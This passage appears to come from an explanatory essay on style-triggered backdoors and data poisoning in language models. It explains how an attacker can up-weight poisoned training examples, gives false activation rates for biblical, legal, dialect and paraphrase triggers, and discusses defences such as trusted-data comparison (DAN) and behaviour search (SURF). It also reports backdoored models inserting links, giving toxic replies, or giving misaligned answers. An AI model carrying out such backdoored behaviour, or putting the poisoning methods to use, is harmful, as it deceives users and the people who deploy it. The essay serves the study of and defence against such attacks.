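An attacker who controls the training run can give the poisoned examples more weight. If each of the 346 mislabelled informal complaints counts ten times, they count as 3,460 against the 1,000 honest ones. The weighted share of informal complaints labelled "positive" rises from 25.7% to 77.6%, so the classifier now fits the training data best by calling informal complaints positive.

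If a network can't distinguish the attacker's informal complaints from anyone else's, the backdoor's success rate must equal its false activation rate, whatever the loss function. Giving the attacker's examples more weight in the loss raises both rates.

A penalty for misfires, like the one in BadStyle, pushes the model to rely on a detail that separates triggered texts from clean texts that resemble them. This can work if such a detail exists and the clean training data contains enough of these similar texts. One of these conditions seems not to have been met for LLaMA-3.1 with legal style, since BadStyle's added loss terms raised the false activation rate along with the success rate.

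### One attacker among 10,000 messages

A low false activation rate can still mean that nearly all activations are accidental. Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages, one of them from the attacker, and the backdoor always fires on the attacker's message. At a false activation rate of 2.5%, the highest for biblical style on support tickets among the fine-tuned models, it also fires on

9,999 × 0.025 ≈ 250

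ordinary messages. Only one activation in 251, or 0.4%, is the attacker's. At the worst rate for legal style, 73.5%, there would be about 7,350 accidental activations, and at the worst rate for ChatGPT's paraphrases, 97.5%, about 9,750. Even a backdoor with a two-word trigger, which misfired on 0.2 to 0.3% of ordinary queries in an earlier experiment, would produce 20 to 30.

Any of the 250 customers who get the same unexplained link in their replies could expose the backdoor. An attacker who just wants the link to reach as many people as possible might accept that risk. Because so many customers set off the backdoor by accident, a message that triggers it is very weak evidence that its sender is the attacker.

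To keep accidental activations to about one, the false activation rate would have to be 0.01%. Wei and colleagues' test of 200 tickets is far too small to establish that. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary messages with no false activations to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher. The result would also apply only to similar messages, and a publisher of Bible commentaries would receive very different messages.

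Other kinds of backdoor are designed to avoid accidental activation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only someone with a secret key can use, and contrasts them with a model's natural weaknesses, which anyone might exploit. A style trigger is more like a natural weakness in this respect, because anyone can write in the style, even without knowing about the attack.

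The table compares some of the planted triggers with two accidental ones, in the last two rows. The percentages in the first three rows are false activation rates on support tickets for the four models that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned.

| Trigger and result | Natural frequency | Specificity | Who can set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical English; adds a link | Very rare in support tickets | 1.0 to 2.5% | The attacker, or someone quoting scripture |
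| Legal register; adds a link | Probably common in business messages | 11.0 to 73.5% | Anyone who writes formally |
| ChatGPT's paraphrasing; adds a link | Unknown, probably rising | 15.0 to 97.5% | Users of the assistant and many careful writers |
| African American Vernacular English; toxic replies | Under 0.2% of documents in large training collections, but everyday language for many people | Varied by model; replies to standard English sometimes became more toxic too | Anyone who writes in the dialect |
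| Emotional tone; adds a political statement | Rare in instruction data, common among users | Fired on no neutral instructions, but on 45.3% after researchers added capitals, punctuation and emoji | Anyone who is upset or types in capitals |
| Formal vocabulary; Tülu 3 writes code | About 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in training, 85% of them in one coding collection | Not measured | Anyone who writes formally |
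| Request for a Python string; GPT-4o gives misaligned answers | Normal in programming | Under 0.4% without the request, 22.3% with it | Programmers, and software that sends such requests |

No column separates the accidental triggers from the planted ones. Formal vocabulary sets off both a planted backdoor and Tülu 3's coding habit, so people who write formally would encounter both.

### Comparing with trusted data

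A defender often has information beyond the suspicious data set. For example, a company with a smaller collection of reviews from a trusted source can check whether a style is as common there and appears with the same labels. This is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' claim that detection is impossible without such information.

In the worked example, 1,000 trusted reviews would contain one or two in biblical style, while 1,000 from the poisoned set would contain about 49. The defender wouldn't have to suspect biblical English in advance, because a classifier trained to tell the two collections apart would probably detect the difference in style.

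Informal English is much harder to catch this way. It would make up about 289 of the 1,000 trusted reviews and 323 of every 1,000 in the poisoned set. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large for a single style, but a defender who checked all 768 traits in a tool like LISA should expect a dozen or more such gaps in clean data. A common register is harder to spot against trusted data than a rare one, but it is a weaker trigger because the network learns less from it.

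He and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, called DAN, which compares the network's internal representations of texts with those of known clean examples. DAN reduced the success rate of the syntactic trigger on AG News from 99.8% to 5.8%, where their own method, which uses no trusted data, had failed. But on SST-2 the attack still succeeded 95.6% of the time. On a data set of questions and answers, DAN missed only 2.4% of the poisoned texts when they made up 20% of the data, but about 75% when they made up 5%.

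The trusted data also has to come from the same kind of writers, and about the same time, as the data being checked. If the trusted reviews were collected before people began polishing their prose with chatbots, honest recent reviews would look like an attack. A comparison can also show only that something has changed, so the church film club's reviews would look as suspicious as the attacker's.

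Using trusted data doesn't help when the data already contains an accidental trigger. Tülu 3 picked up its odd habits from training collections that its developers had chosen themselves. To find such habits, Murray and colleagues built SURF, a program that tests a model's behaviour directly. It generates prompts from random combinations of features, such as formal wording or a yes-or-no question, has another model score the answers for a particular fault, and then favours the features of the prompts whose answers scored worst.

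SURF found misplaced behaviour in every model tested, including several commercial models from late 2025. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The search requires neither access to the training data nor a guess about the trigger, so it might also find a style planted as a trigger. But the user has to describe the fault to look for, and someone who has bought a backdoored model may not know what the attacker made it do.
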